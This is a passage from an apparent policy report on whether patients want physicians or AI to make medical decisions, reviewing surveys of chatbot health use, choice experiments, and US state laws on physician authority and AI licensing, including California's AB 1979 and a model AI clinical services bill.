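The numerator is the difference in value between the best and worst versions of the feature, and the denominator is the sum of those differences across all the features. Suppose an experiment has only two features, accuracy and a physician's involvement, and that each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.02 and the physician's involvement is worth 0.4. If accuracy runs from 60% to 100%, its difference is 0.8, and the physician's involvement accounts for a third of the total. If accuracy runs from 85% to 95%, its difference is 0.2, and the physician's involvement accounts for two-thirds. The "most important" feature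 changes from accuracy to the physician's involvement even though people's values are the same in both experiments.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, ranked as the most important factor in 17 of 30 medical contexts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges of values offered to participants may have contributed to such results. In one experiment, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the wait for a diagnosis ranged only from zero to 30 minutes.

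The later work therefore qualifies Longoni's result. People may prefer a physician when accuracy is equal, but many are more willing to use AI if it gives a better diagnosis. Kirchberger cites a large US study in which people divided almost evenly between a human specialist and an "AI clinic". Bracic and colleagues cite research by Robertson and others in which people chose AI much more often if they learned that it was accurate or if a primary care clinician nudged them towards it. They also cite a study by Frank and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer AI if they trusted it and thought that clinicians would ignore their unique characteristics. Longoni's students also worried about being treated as a typical case, but that worry made them avoid the computer.

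### Four wishes in one question

People who tell a pollster they want human oversight may mean at least four things. The man with chest pain may want a physician to decide whether he goes home, to check the AI's decision, to explain it to him, or to take the blame if he has a heart attack that night. A hospital could grant some of these wishes and not others. Even Bracic's experiment does not separate them, because participants learned only that a clinician was "present", not whether she was there to correct the AI or just to answer questions.

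The evidence is strongest that patients want a human to check the AI's work. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, a November 2026 newsletter from a health policy research organisation, describes new polling in which more adults are open to medical AI if a human conducts a final review. In Pew's figures, 50% are open to AI in some form for diagnosis, but only 3% are open to it without human review. For analysing scans, the figures are 66% and 6%.

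Gallup came closer than Pew to distinguishing a physician who checks AI's decisions from one who makes the decisions. It asked how comfortable people would be if AI decided and a physician could override it, and if a physician decided with some help from AI. For medical images, 53% were comfortable with the AI deciding and 52% with the physician deciding. For medicines, the figures were 49% and 45%. With no physician involved, comfort fell to 13% for images and 11% for medicines. Most people who would accept AI seem not to mind if it decides first, as long as a physician can override it.

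More than three times as many of Kirchberger's respondents chose a physician who decides and then consults AI as chose an AI whose diagnosis a physician confirms. Many people would therefore rather have a physician decide, but roughly half the public would accept an AI's decision if a physician could step in.

Gallup's respondents may have pictured a physician reading every scan, not one supervising hundreds of cases at once. In Kirchberger's survey, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would accept AI's results without questioning them, so a doctor's signature alone would probably not satisfy these respondents. Respondents weren't told in any of the three surveys that physician review can also add errors. If people want review because they think it makes care safer, learning this might change their minds.

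Far fewer studies have tested whether patients want a human who explains. *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (Holm, Ploug and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2021 survey in which 643 Danish adults rated their agreement with five statements about AI in medical diagnosis, from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree).

| "It is important for me that…" | Average score |
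|---|---|
| a human being is responsible for the decision | 1.36 |
| a human being can explain the AI's decision | 1.49 |
| I know that the AI does not discriminate | 1.53 |
| the AI performs at least as well as a human | 1.57 |
| I know that AI was involved | 1.61 |

The Danes clearly liked the idea of a human who can explain, but they also liked everything else on the list, and they could agree with as many statements as they wanted. When people have to choose, explanation seems to matter less. In Zhang's review, explainability came first in only one of the 30 contexts, and it meant a feature of the AI rather than a conversation with a physician. Pew also found that 61% were open to AI explaining lab results, though most of them wanted a human to review the explanation.

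Having a human who can be blamed came first on the Danish list, and some choice experiments support that result. Responsibility was the most important feature in an experiment with 1,027 Danes and in another with 596 people in Singapore. By the classification in Zhang's review, only three other experiments included responsibility, and effectiveness mattered most in all three. Two of them were about breast screening, where people may think more about missed cancers than about who is responsible for them.

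Holm and colleagues conclude from their Danish survey that people want a human "to make the final decision". But the survey question was about human responsibility, and a person can be responsible for a decision she did not make. A legislator who cited the survey in favour of physician primacy would be treating answers about responsibility as answers about who should decide.

Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, plan to measure acceptance and blame separately. They hope to recruit about 300 Romanian adults to read four scenarios about planning facial surgery. In the least autonomous, an AI analyses the images and the surgeon makes every decision. In the most autonomous, the AI writes the plan and the surgeon reviews it but rarely changes it. After each scenario, participants will rate how acceptable it is and how responsible the surgeon, the hospital and the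 developer would be for an error. The AI's task also changes between scenarios, so a drop in acceptance could reflect people's view of the technology as well as the surgeon's smaller role. The team will ask how sophisticated each system seems to help separate these effects.

A medical board could commission a simpler test with twelve versions of the chest-pain story. The versions would vary who makes the decision (the AI alone, the AI with a physician checking, or a physician), who explains it (the physician or the AI), and who is accountable for it (the physician or the company). If people accepted the AI's decision as long as a physician explained it, the board would have little basis in public opinion for reserving the decision itself for physicians.

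Many patients also want some authority of their own. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 63% wanted more say over whether their providers use AI, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. A rule that leaves the choice of AI entirely to physicians would not give patients more say. In the same survey, 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about any use of AI in their care. Chen and Cui's result gives physicians a reason to keep quiet, because a physician who tells patients she uses AI may lose some of their trust. She could lose more if they find out later. Dina and colleagues cite experiments in which patients reacted badly when nobody had told them about the AI.

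### Countries, ages and incomes

Cancer patients seem fairly open to AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of 2,114 patients in 15 countries. Nine of the studies asked whether patients preferred a physician, an AI or both, and most patients preferred a physician who uses AI. In one of them, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over screening by a physician alone or an AI alone. Some patients said they would trust AI alone, particularly if it had proved more accurate. Several studies found that patients' trust in AI depended on their physician's endorsement, which would leave physicians with some influence even if the AI could work without them.

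Patients whose cancer had spread made up less than 5% of the total. They face some of the hardest choices about treatment. Hilbers and colleagues suggest these patients may fear that an AI would recommend less aggressive care because it predicts a poor outcome.

The review found more acceptance of AI in Asia and more scepticism in Europe and North America. This comparison is weak because the Asian evidence consists of two studies with a total of 687 patients and a report on a single patient, and the studies did not all ask the same questions. The Weibo posts also suggest that many people in China want physicians to keep the final say. In Zhang's review, Chinese tuberculosis patients and members of the Australian public were both willing to pay more for AI with human involvement than for AI alone. Denmark and Singapore have very different health systems and cultures, but people in both put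 responsibility first.

Patients who know more about AI are usually more accepting of it. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 62.0% of patients were positive about health facilities that use AI to assist in diagnosis. The figure was 79.7% among those who called themselves AI experts and 46.2% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. But people who like a technology are more likely to learn about it, so teaching other patients about AI might not make them more accepting.

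Young Americans' views give reason to doubt that familiarity with AI will make patients accept it. In 2022, 44% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would improve patients' health, and 29% said it would make patients' health worse. By 2026, 31% expected better health and 45% worse. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose from 34% to 42%. Holm and colleagues had found that younger Danes cared slightly less than older ones about safeguards such as a responsible human, but still cared a good deal. They warned developers and regulators not to expect these preferences to fade as one generation replaces another, and Pew's results so far support that warning.

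Americans' comfort with medical AI varies even more by income than by age. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of people with high incomes would be comfortable with their doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, compared with 22% of those with low incomes. The figures were 41% for people with postgraduate degrees and 25% for those with no more than a high-school education, and 36% for men and 24% for women. Advocates of medical AI often argue that it could reach people who have trouble seeing a physician. Bracic and colleagues warn that a strong preference for a clinician limits this use. If poorer patients are the first to get AI without a clinician, hospitals will be giving it to the people who say they are least comfortable with it.

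## Checking whether patients act on what they say

People who tell a pollster they would rather see a physician don't have to wait for her or pay her. Their revealed preference, what they choose when the options, waits and prices are real, could be quite different. Few health systems let patients choose between a physician and an AI, so the best evidence comes from the use of ordinary chatbots, which cost little or nothing and answer at any hour.

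### One in three Americans

The emergency physician Hashem Zikry wrote in the Los Angeles Times that one in three Americans now turn to AI chatbots "to diagnose symptoms and direct care", twice as many as a year earlier. He didn't name a source, but both numbers match *The tortoise and the hare of care*, a report by Rock Health, which invests in digital health. The firm surveyed 8,000 US adults online in December 2025 and found that 32% had used a chatbot for health information, up from 16% a year before.

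The survey supports a weaker claim than Zikry's. Rock Health counted anyone who had ever asked a chatbot about symptoms, treatments, medicines or any other health or wellness topic, so someone who had asked one question about stretching exercises was included. Of these users, 56% had sought a diagnosis, or 18% of all adults.

By the summer of 2026 the share was probably higher. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 25% of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, so one in four is a better figure for diagnosis than one in three. In the same survey, 22% used them to learn about treatments, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor.

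The main surveys have fairly similar results for any use of AI for health, though they cover different periods. KFF (2026) covered the past year, a later KFF poll covered monthly use, and West Health covered the past 30 days.

| Survey | Date | Who counts as a user | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | October–December 2025 | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | 25% |
| Rock Health | December 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for health information | 32% |
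| KFF | February–March 2026 | Used AI for health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

Frequent use is much rarer. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* cites a Pew survey from October 2025 in which 7% of adults used chatbots for health information often or extremely often, and 59% never did.

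Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that a much higher share of adults, 51%, had made an important health decision using AI without consulting a professional. This is hard to reconcile with surveys in which only about a third of respondents use AI for health at all. The centre may have asked only people who use AI, or respondents may have counted decisions about diet and exercise. The figure therefore doesn't establish that half the public has stopped asking physicians.

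### After the chatbot answers

KFF found that 58% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a clinician, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Young adults were the least likely to follow up. Among all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked but not seen a clinician, so nearly six in ten of those who asked did not follow up.

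Many of these questions never needed a physician, so failing to follow up doesn't prove that the chatbot replaced one. West Health asked about this more directly, and 14% of recent users said they had skipped a provider visit they would otherwise have made because of what the AI told them. West Health converts this to roughly 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million adults it estimates had used AI for health is about 9 million. Some of them avoided an unnecessary visit and others may have missed a serious illness, but the survey can't show how many were in each group.

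Some people act on AI advice alone even when they have insurance. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026) cites an August survey of 1,250 insured adults in which 15% had acted on AI advice without first consulting a doctor. In Rock Health's survey, 18% of users had adjusted a medication after talking to a chatbot. If these were prescription drugs, the patients were making a decision that the law gives to physicians, although some may have asked one first.

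Most people who use AI for health seem to use it alongside clinicians, not in place of them. Rock Health found that users got more of every kind of care than non-users did, despite reporting similar health. It also found that 85% of users trusted health information from clinicians, compared with 88% of non-users. A chatbot gives users a first opinion, but it usually can't order a scan or write a prescription. Physicians are losing some of their standing as the people to ask first, but their legal power is mostly unaffected.

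Speed explains more of this behaviour than cost does. Of the users KFF surveyed, 65% said a major reason was getting information quickly, 36% that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19% that they couldn't afford to see a provider. The Associated Press's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about symptoms instead of calling her doctor.

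### A three-week wait and a $60 fee

Suppose a hairdresser has had heartburn most nights for a month. She would rather see a physician than use an AI, and the difference is worth $120 to her. The nearest physician can see her in three weeks and charges $60. An AI will advise her tonight for nothing. Each day of waiting costs her the equivalent of $4 in lost sleep and worry. She will choose the physician as long as

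fee + $4 × days of waiting < $120

Three weeks of waiting costs her $84, and the $60 fee brings the total to $144, so she uses the AI. She would choose differently if the wait fell below 15 days with the fee unchanged, or if the fee fell below $36 with the wait unchanged.

| Physician's fee | Wait at which she switches to the AI |
|---|---|
| $0 | 30 days |
| $36 | 21 days |
| $60 | 15 days |
| $100 | 5 days |
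| $120 | Same day |

If a pollster had called the patient that morning, she would have truthfully said that she preferred a physician. But the pollster would not have asked whether she would pay $60 and lose three weeks of sleep to see one. She may use the AI tonight and still keep the appointment.

A patient who uses a chatbot for heartburn would still go to an emergency department if she were vomiting blood, and a physician might then be worth thousands of dollars to her. A regulator therefore can't infer from chatbot use for heartburn that people would accept AI for cancer.

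It also reveals little about people with less money. Her brother has the same symptoms and likes physicians just as much, but he is behind on his rent, so the $60 fee matters as much to him as $120 would to her. He would use the AI even if the physician could see him today. Anyone who looked only at their choices would wrongly conclude that he cared less about seeing a physician. In West Health's survey, 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

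### When the alternative is no care

Zikry's main argument for AI is about people like the brother. In the Los Angeles Times, he describes a diabetic who hasn't seen his specialist for months because appointments are scarce, and urinary infections that spread to the kidneys because they aren't treated promptly. He argues that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing". He works for Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to provide care, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

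Few adults cite cost or lack of access to care as a major reason for using AI. In KFF's survey, about 6% of all adults cited cost, and about 6% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year. But access matters far more to some groups. Among AI users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason.

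Uninsured adults are also more likely to seek health information from AI. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* uses KFF's data to report that 40% of them had done so, against 31% of insured adults. The gap seems to come from mental health, for which 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults had used AI, since KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health. Even patients with a good doctor may have nobody to ask at night, and in West Health's survey, 42% of recent users had wanted help outside office hours.

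In 2024 the US Health Resources and Services Administration projected that the country would still be short about 187,000 physicians in 2037, with the worst shortages outside cities. The United States has no official national data on how long patients wait to see a physician, but the staffing firm AMN Healthcare found in 2025 that new patients in 15 large cities waited a little over three weeks on average to see a family physician.

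In late 2025, more than seven million planned hospital treatments in England had yet to begin, according to NHS England. About three in five patients were within the 18-week limit, against a target of 92%. A chatbot can't shorten the queue for a hip replacement, except perhaps by reducing the number of people who join it unnecessarily. The access argument is therefore strongest for advice, routine prescriptions and follow-up, where the patient mainly needs someone's judgement.

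Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, said in December 2025 that its AI health assistant, Afu, had about 15 million monthly users, more than half of them in smaller cities. Experienced physicians are concentrated in China's big cities, and many patients travel to crowded hospitals there for a consultation of a few minutes. Afu also connects users with human physicians, so some users go on to see one. The figures come from the company and don't show how many users would have preferred a physician. Still, AI health advice is evidently widely used in China even though many people there, like those who posted on Weibo, want physicians to keep the final say.

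A book passage in Microsoft's *What AI's impact on individuals means for the health workforce and industry* predicts drastic shortages of clinicians in China and other ageing countries. Its author asked a colleague who was retiring from primary care to recommend a replacement. Even for himself, the colleague could think only of expensive concierge practices, which charge extra for shorter waits and longer appointments.

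Not all physicians who work with poorer patients accept AI as the remedy. In The Nation (2026), doctors who treat many people from marginalised communities objected to Wachter's article presenting AI as a way to fix an expensive and inefficient system. They wrote that health workers need many things, but not "a takeover by artificial intelligence companies". A shortage of physicians means that patients need more care, which is, on its face, a reason to train more physicians. It doesn't show that physicians should lose final authority over that care.

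Training more physicians takes a long time, though. An American physician usually spends at least 11 years in college, medical school and residency, so a student who starts college in 2027 will be ready in about 2038. Having physicians review an AI's proposals instead of holding full appointments would help sooner. If an appointment takes 20 minutes and checking a proposal takes five, a physician could serve four patients in the time she now gives to one. But that helps patients only if five minutes is long enough to catch the AI's mistakes.

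The access argument justifies letting an AI act alone only where no clinician is available, such as a rural county at night, and not in a city clinic with appointments open that afternoon. Its advocates rarely mention this limit. A legislature that accepted the argument could permit autonomous AI only where waits exceeded a set length. However, a health system with a cheap stopgap might have less reason to hire the physicians who would make it unnecessary.

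### Rising use and falling comfort

Americans are using AI more for health while becoming less open to it in their care. In June 2024, KFF found that 17% of adults used chatbots for health information at least monthly, and by May 2026, 29% did. Over the same two years, the share of adults who had used a chatbot for any purpose rose from 33% to 49%, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Yet in the Ohio State poll, the share open to AI in their own care fell.

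The two trends may not conflict, because the questions about comfort concern how physicians and hospitals use AI, not how patients use it themselves. A patient who consults a chatbot can ignore its answer, but if her physician consults one, she may not see the answer or know that it exists. The trends may also come from different people. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health. Among those who were more concerned than excited, 21% still did.

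Ravi Tripathi, the chief health informatics officer at Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, attributes the fall in openness to the disappointment that usually follows excitement over a new technology. He expects it to reverse within two to five years. People have already become more confident in their ability to judge chatbots. In 2024, KFF found that 56% were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. In 2026, 56% were confident that they could do so with health information. The two polls may have worded the question differently, and people who are confident may still judge wrongly.

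AI can't have caused most of the recent fall in trust in physicians, which began before chatbots could have had much effect. In Gallup's yearly poll on the honesty and ethics of professions, the share of Americans who rated medical doctors highly dropped from 77% in 2020 to 62% in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and to 53% in 2024. Ratings were unusually high in 2020, early in the pandemic, so the fall looks steeper than it would from an ordinary year. But people who have lost confidence in physicians may be more willing to ask AI, and 21% of West Health's recent users said one reason they used it was that they had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

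### Who gets the economy class

Wachter forecasts that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", both cheaper and lower in quality. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had earlier predicted something similar in a book excerpted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. He imagined insurance plans that tempt people with "last year's medicine at last year's prices", and expected the lower tiers of care to be the first with purely automated diagnosis. The JAMA viewpoint *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* disagrees about quality, forecasting that AI alone will give better care in cognitive work.

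Physicians' care would probably cost more than AI-only care under either forecast, because physicians' time is expensive however good the AI is. The forecasts differ on what the extra money buys. If AI-only care keeps patients just as healthy, they save money and miss only the company of a physician, and legislators would have little reason to forbid it. If AI-only care misses more cancers, poorer patients will die of illnesses that richer patients survive. If the viewpoint is right that physicians make care slightly worse, richer patients will pay extra for slightly worse care.

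Current behaviour fits Wachter and Pasquale's account of who would go without a physician. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. But poorer users are much more likely to turn to AI because they can't pay for a visit. They already use it more often in place of a physician, while richer users more often add it to the care they get. None of these surveys measured whether people who used AI instead of a physician got better or worse care.

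Wachter's upper tier also depends on people continuing to value a physician enough to pay to see one. KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) presents him as arguing that the relationship between doctor and patient may be easier to replace than physicians believe. Emanuel told Axios' *Future of Health Care* that the profession has to ask "what is our value-add to patients?" The hairdresser put that value at $120. If a better AI, or a year of getting used to one, reduced it to $50, she would no longer pay $60 to see a physician the same day. An insurer could lead her to the same choice by raising the physician's fee, even if she valued the physician as much as before.

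### Measuring erosion

A medical board that looked only at the number of chatbot users couldn't tell whether people no longer preferred physicians or could no longer reach them. Three measures, repeated every year, would help distinguish the two.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of first contacts made with AI | Ask a random sample of adults whom or what they consulted first about their latest new symptom | Clinic records leave out people who never came |
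| Share who will wait or pay for a physician | Offer AI advice today or a physician later, and vary the wait and the fee | Longer waits can look like a weaker preference |
| Share who decline AI when offered both | Offer both on the same day at the same price, and explain what each does | Nobody can decline an AI without knowing about it |

Patients may not tell the clinic that they turned to AI first. TechTarget cites data from the booking company Zocdoc showing that 39% of patients feared their doctor would judge them for using it. A board should therefore ask the public directly and anonymously. It also can't rely on clinicians' impressions of what patients want. Thompson reports that 56% of patients were comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, but only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be.

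To measure willingness to wait, a clinic could offer people with minor complaints a choice between an AI consultation that day and a physician's appointment in three, 10 or 21 days, with the wait assigned at random. If 60% chose to wait 10 days in 2027 but only 45% did in 2029, for the same fee and the same kinds of complaint, the preference for physicians would have weakened. If the share willing to wait 10 days stayed at 60% but the clinic's usual wait grew from 10 days to 21, more patients would end up with AI even though they wanted physicians as much as before, and the clinic could bring them back by hiring more physicians.

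Counting refusals would be hardest, because most patients never get the choice. According to CBS News, 46% of respondents in Pew Research Center's June survey didn't know whether anyone had ever used AI in their care, and Pew found that 53% thought they had little or no say in its use. To count refusals, a hospital would first have to ask patients, and it should report their answers by income. Otherwise, a steady average could hide a growing number of poor patients who accept AI only because they have stopped expecting to see a physician.

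## Writing physician authority into law

Legislatures can pay for more appointments to bring patients back to physicians, but they need a different remedy if hospitals, insurers or software companies are handing decisions to AI. Many states passed laws about this in 2026. According to KFF, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed during the year. Human oversight of AI in health care was among the most common subjects. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

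These laws apply to different parties. Several prohibit hospitals from doing things that software companies may still do, so legislators have to check whom a law covers as well as what it forbids.

### Refusing AI a licence or a title

California's Medical Practice Act already allows only a licensed natural person to practise medicine. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the Medical Board of California interprets this to mean that AI may not diagnose or treat patients or present itself as a physician. Physicians may still use AI as a tool. They don't have to see patients in person or talk to them in real time, as long as treating them this way meets the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonable clinician.

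That proviso could let AI take over much of the work without a change to the statute, because the standard depends on what other careful physicians do. If most of them came to approve treatment based on a history that an AI had taken by chat, a physician who did the same would probably be practising lawfully.

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, which it announced with the words "don't call it doctor". The policy doesn't bind legislatures, and it leaves room for other kinds of licence. The AMA's October framework for agentic AI also uses the word "licensure", and Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, quotes the footnote that defines it: "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". A state could therefore take the decision on normal mammograms away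 from radiologists and authorise an AI to report them without contradicting the AMA's policy, as long as nobody called the AI a physician.

California law already made it a crime for an unlicensed person to use a physician's title, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extended the rule to AI. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, the ban covers any term, letter or phrase in an AI's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed person is giving the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and a licensing board can ask a court to stop it. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board similarly went to court over a chatbot that had allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

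This kind of ban keeps patients from being deceived about who is advising them. It does little to protect physicians' authority, because a chatbot that identifies itself as software can give the same advice. Britain's 1858 reform similarly penalized people who falsely claimed to be registered practitioners but let unregistered people practice medicine.

### Reserving a service for people

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it writes. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000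 per violation.

Other legislatures followed. KFF counts at least five states that restricted AI in mental health care in 2026, generally by requiring a licensed person to provide therapy, and California legislators considered a bill with the same name as the Illinois act. These laws mostly put psychologists, social workers and counsellors in charge, so they reserve the work for humans rather than for physicians in particular. But a legislature could write a similar law for physicians, such as one forbidding any company to offer a diagnosis of chest pain unless a physician makes it.

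The weakness of such a law is in how it defines the service. The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A woman who describes her panic attacks to a general-purpose chatbot may get an answer that looks a lot like therapy, even though the company never advertised any. If the ban does cover such conversations, some people will lose the only help they have, particularly the uninsured, who are more likely than others to use AI for mental health.

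### Barring denials by AI alone

Insurers have faced the most consistent legislation. California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* explains that insurers may use AI to review treatment requests but not to make the final decision. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary, so the act doesn't reserve the decision for physicians, despite its name.

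By KFF's count, eight more states passed laws in 2026 that limit insurers' power to deny or reduce coverage by relying solely on AI. Washington's law is typical. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* reports that it requires a licensed or qualified health professional to make the final adverse decision, and allows an AI to assist only if it takes the patient's own condition into account. Utah requires the professional to use independent medical judgment instead of relying on the AI's recommendation.

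Such laws usually let an insurer's AI approve a request, such as one for a heart scan, but not refuse it. This is sensible if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, and it spares patients a wait when nobody disputes the request. It also lets physicians employed by the insurer overrule the patient's own physician.

Many patients fall outside these laws. Most Americans insured through a large employer are in plans the employer funds itself, and a 1974 federal statute generally exempts those plans from state insurance law. Private Medicare plans follow federal rules, and Holland & Knight describes federal guidance on how those plans may use AI in deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. The word "solely" also limits these laws, because a reviewer who glances at the patient's chart before signing the AI's proposed refusal has relied on something besides the AI.

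### California's law on independent judgement

Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to protecting what a clinician does with an AI's advice. Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote it and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. It changed a great deal before the governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

According to a National Nurses United fact sheet, the first version of California's AB 1979 would have banned using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement, including assessments, diagnoses, clinical notes and patient handovers between clinicians. A State Assembly committee replaced this with a ban on basing a clinical decision solely on AI. The Senate deleted the committee's version of the ban in July. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the text that became law.

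| | Version of 23 April | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on AI | The hospital ensures that no clinical decision is based solely on an AI's output | No such rule |
| The clinician's judgement | She "exercises independent professional judgment" when she approves a decision based on AI | The hospital takes reasonable steps so that she "retains the ability to exercise" it |
| AI acting alone | No separate ban | AI may not independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person |
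| AI directing unlicensed staff | Banned for work that needs a licence | The same |
| Penalty | Up to $2,500 per violation, and an injunction for unlicensed practice | Discipline of physicians by their board, and an injunction for unlicensed practice |

Suppose a hospital's AI drafts the discharge of the man with chest pain, and the physician signs it after eight seconds without opening his heart tracing. Under April's version, the hospital would have broken the law twice, because the decision rested on the AI alone and because the physician exercised no judgement of her own. The enacted text protects her opportunity to judge the case herself but doesn't require her to use it, so the hospital probably complies if it gave her the tracing, a way to override the draft and the freedom to do so.

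Even after the deletion, the AI can't send the man home with no clinician involved, because of the ban on AI acting alone. That ban is a stronger protection than anything in April's version. But it applies only to functions "required by law" to be performed by someone with a licence, so its reach depends on other statutes. If California later let AI renew prescriptions, the ban would no longer cover renewals, even without any amendment to AB 1979.

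A licensing board might still argue that a physician with one minute per draft has no real ability to judge. The statute doesn't rule out this argument, because it defines neither "ability" nor "reasonable steps". The board would win more easily against a hospital that punished physicians for overrides than against one that merely kept them busy.

Hospitals and software companies had fought the earlier wording. In June the California Hospital Association told senators that AI tools detect cancer early and warn staff when a patient is getting worse (*AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026). Opponents also complained that the bill didn't distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). That complaint was fair for April's text, which counted teaching patients about their illness and writing some kinds of notes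 as clinical decisions. The hospital association was neutral on the version that passed, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

Some physicians were among the opponents. In May the Medical Board of California listed the California Medical Association and the state's radiologists as opposed unless the legislature amended the bill. Physicians may not welcome such a rule because, while it protects their judgement, it also lets a regulator check whether they used it.

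The weaker duty also has a reasonable argument behind it, since a physician who second-guesses a very accurate AI can add more errors than she removes. But Bonta cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased AI, and she concluded that a human in the loop is no panacea. Those clinicians could have disagreed with the AI but went along with it, so a law that guarantees only the ability to disagree wouldn't have helped their patients.

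The enacted section has weaker enforcement than earlier drafts. It places the duty on hospitals, clinics and medical offices but singles out only physicians for discipline. July's version also set out penalties for hospitals and clinics. It would have put the rule in the Health and Safety Code, where a breach by a licensed facility is generally a crime, as the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) explain. The final version is in the Business and Professions Code. Agencies keep any other powers they have, but the section itself sets no fine for a hospital that neglects its duty.

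The law's rule on independent judgement also doesn't cover companies that sell AI directly to patients, though a company that offers a health chatbot must protect patients' information as a clinic would. Where the rule does apply, it protects any licensed clinician working within her scope of practice, so a nurse or pharmacist can supply the judgement instead of a physician.

### A licence for AI companies

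The Cicero Institute, a policy group that the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up, wants states to license clinical AI. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new kind of health care provider, a company with a state licence to deliver care through AI. With the highest grade of licence, the company's AI could diagnose, treat, triage and prescribe without a person supervising each case, even in an emergency.

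The institute argues that patients are already waiting because there are too few clinicians, and that people will use AI for their health whatever legislators do. It therefore sees the choice as between AI that is licensed, insured and required to report harm, and consumer apps that are none of these. Patients would have a right to know that an AI is treating them and could ask for a human review. In its summary for legislators, the institute adds that AI could take over routine screening and diagnosis from physicians, especially in rural areas.

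A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its results were at least as good as a reasonably prudent human provider's. The AMA proposed a similar test in October, so the disagreement is about who has to prove what, and how soon.

The state would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and 90 days to decide on it. The August 2026 version only promised a decision by that deadline. Under the next version, dated 25 September, a company automatically gets a provisional licence on its sworn statement if the state misses the deadline, according to Nonalgorithmic. A deadline protects applicants from a board that would rather never answer. But the Kenyan trial of AI advice took from April to July just to enrol its patients, so a regulator who wanted new evidence couldn't get it within 90 days. She would have to refuse the licence or rely on what the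 company had sent. If her office missed the deadline because it was short of staff, the company would get a provisional licence without any decision.

The voting rules also favour AI. The governor would appoint a board of nine: four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as AI, engineering or hospital management. None of the clinicians has to be a physician. Any rule restricting what licensed AI may do would need a two-thirds majority, or six votes. The clinicians and the public member have five votes together, so they would need at least one of the other four members to pass a restriction.

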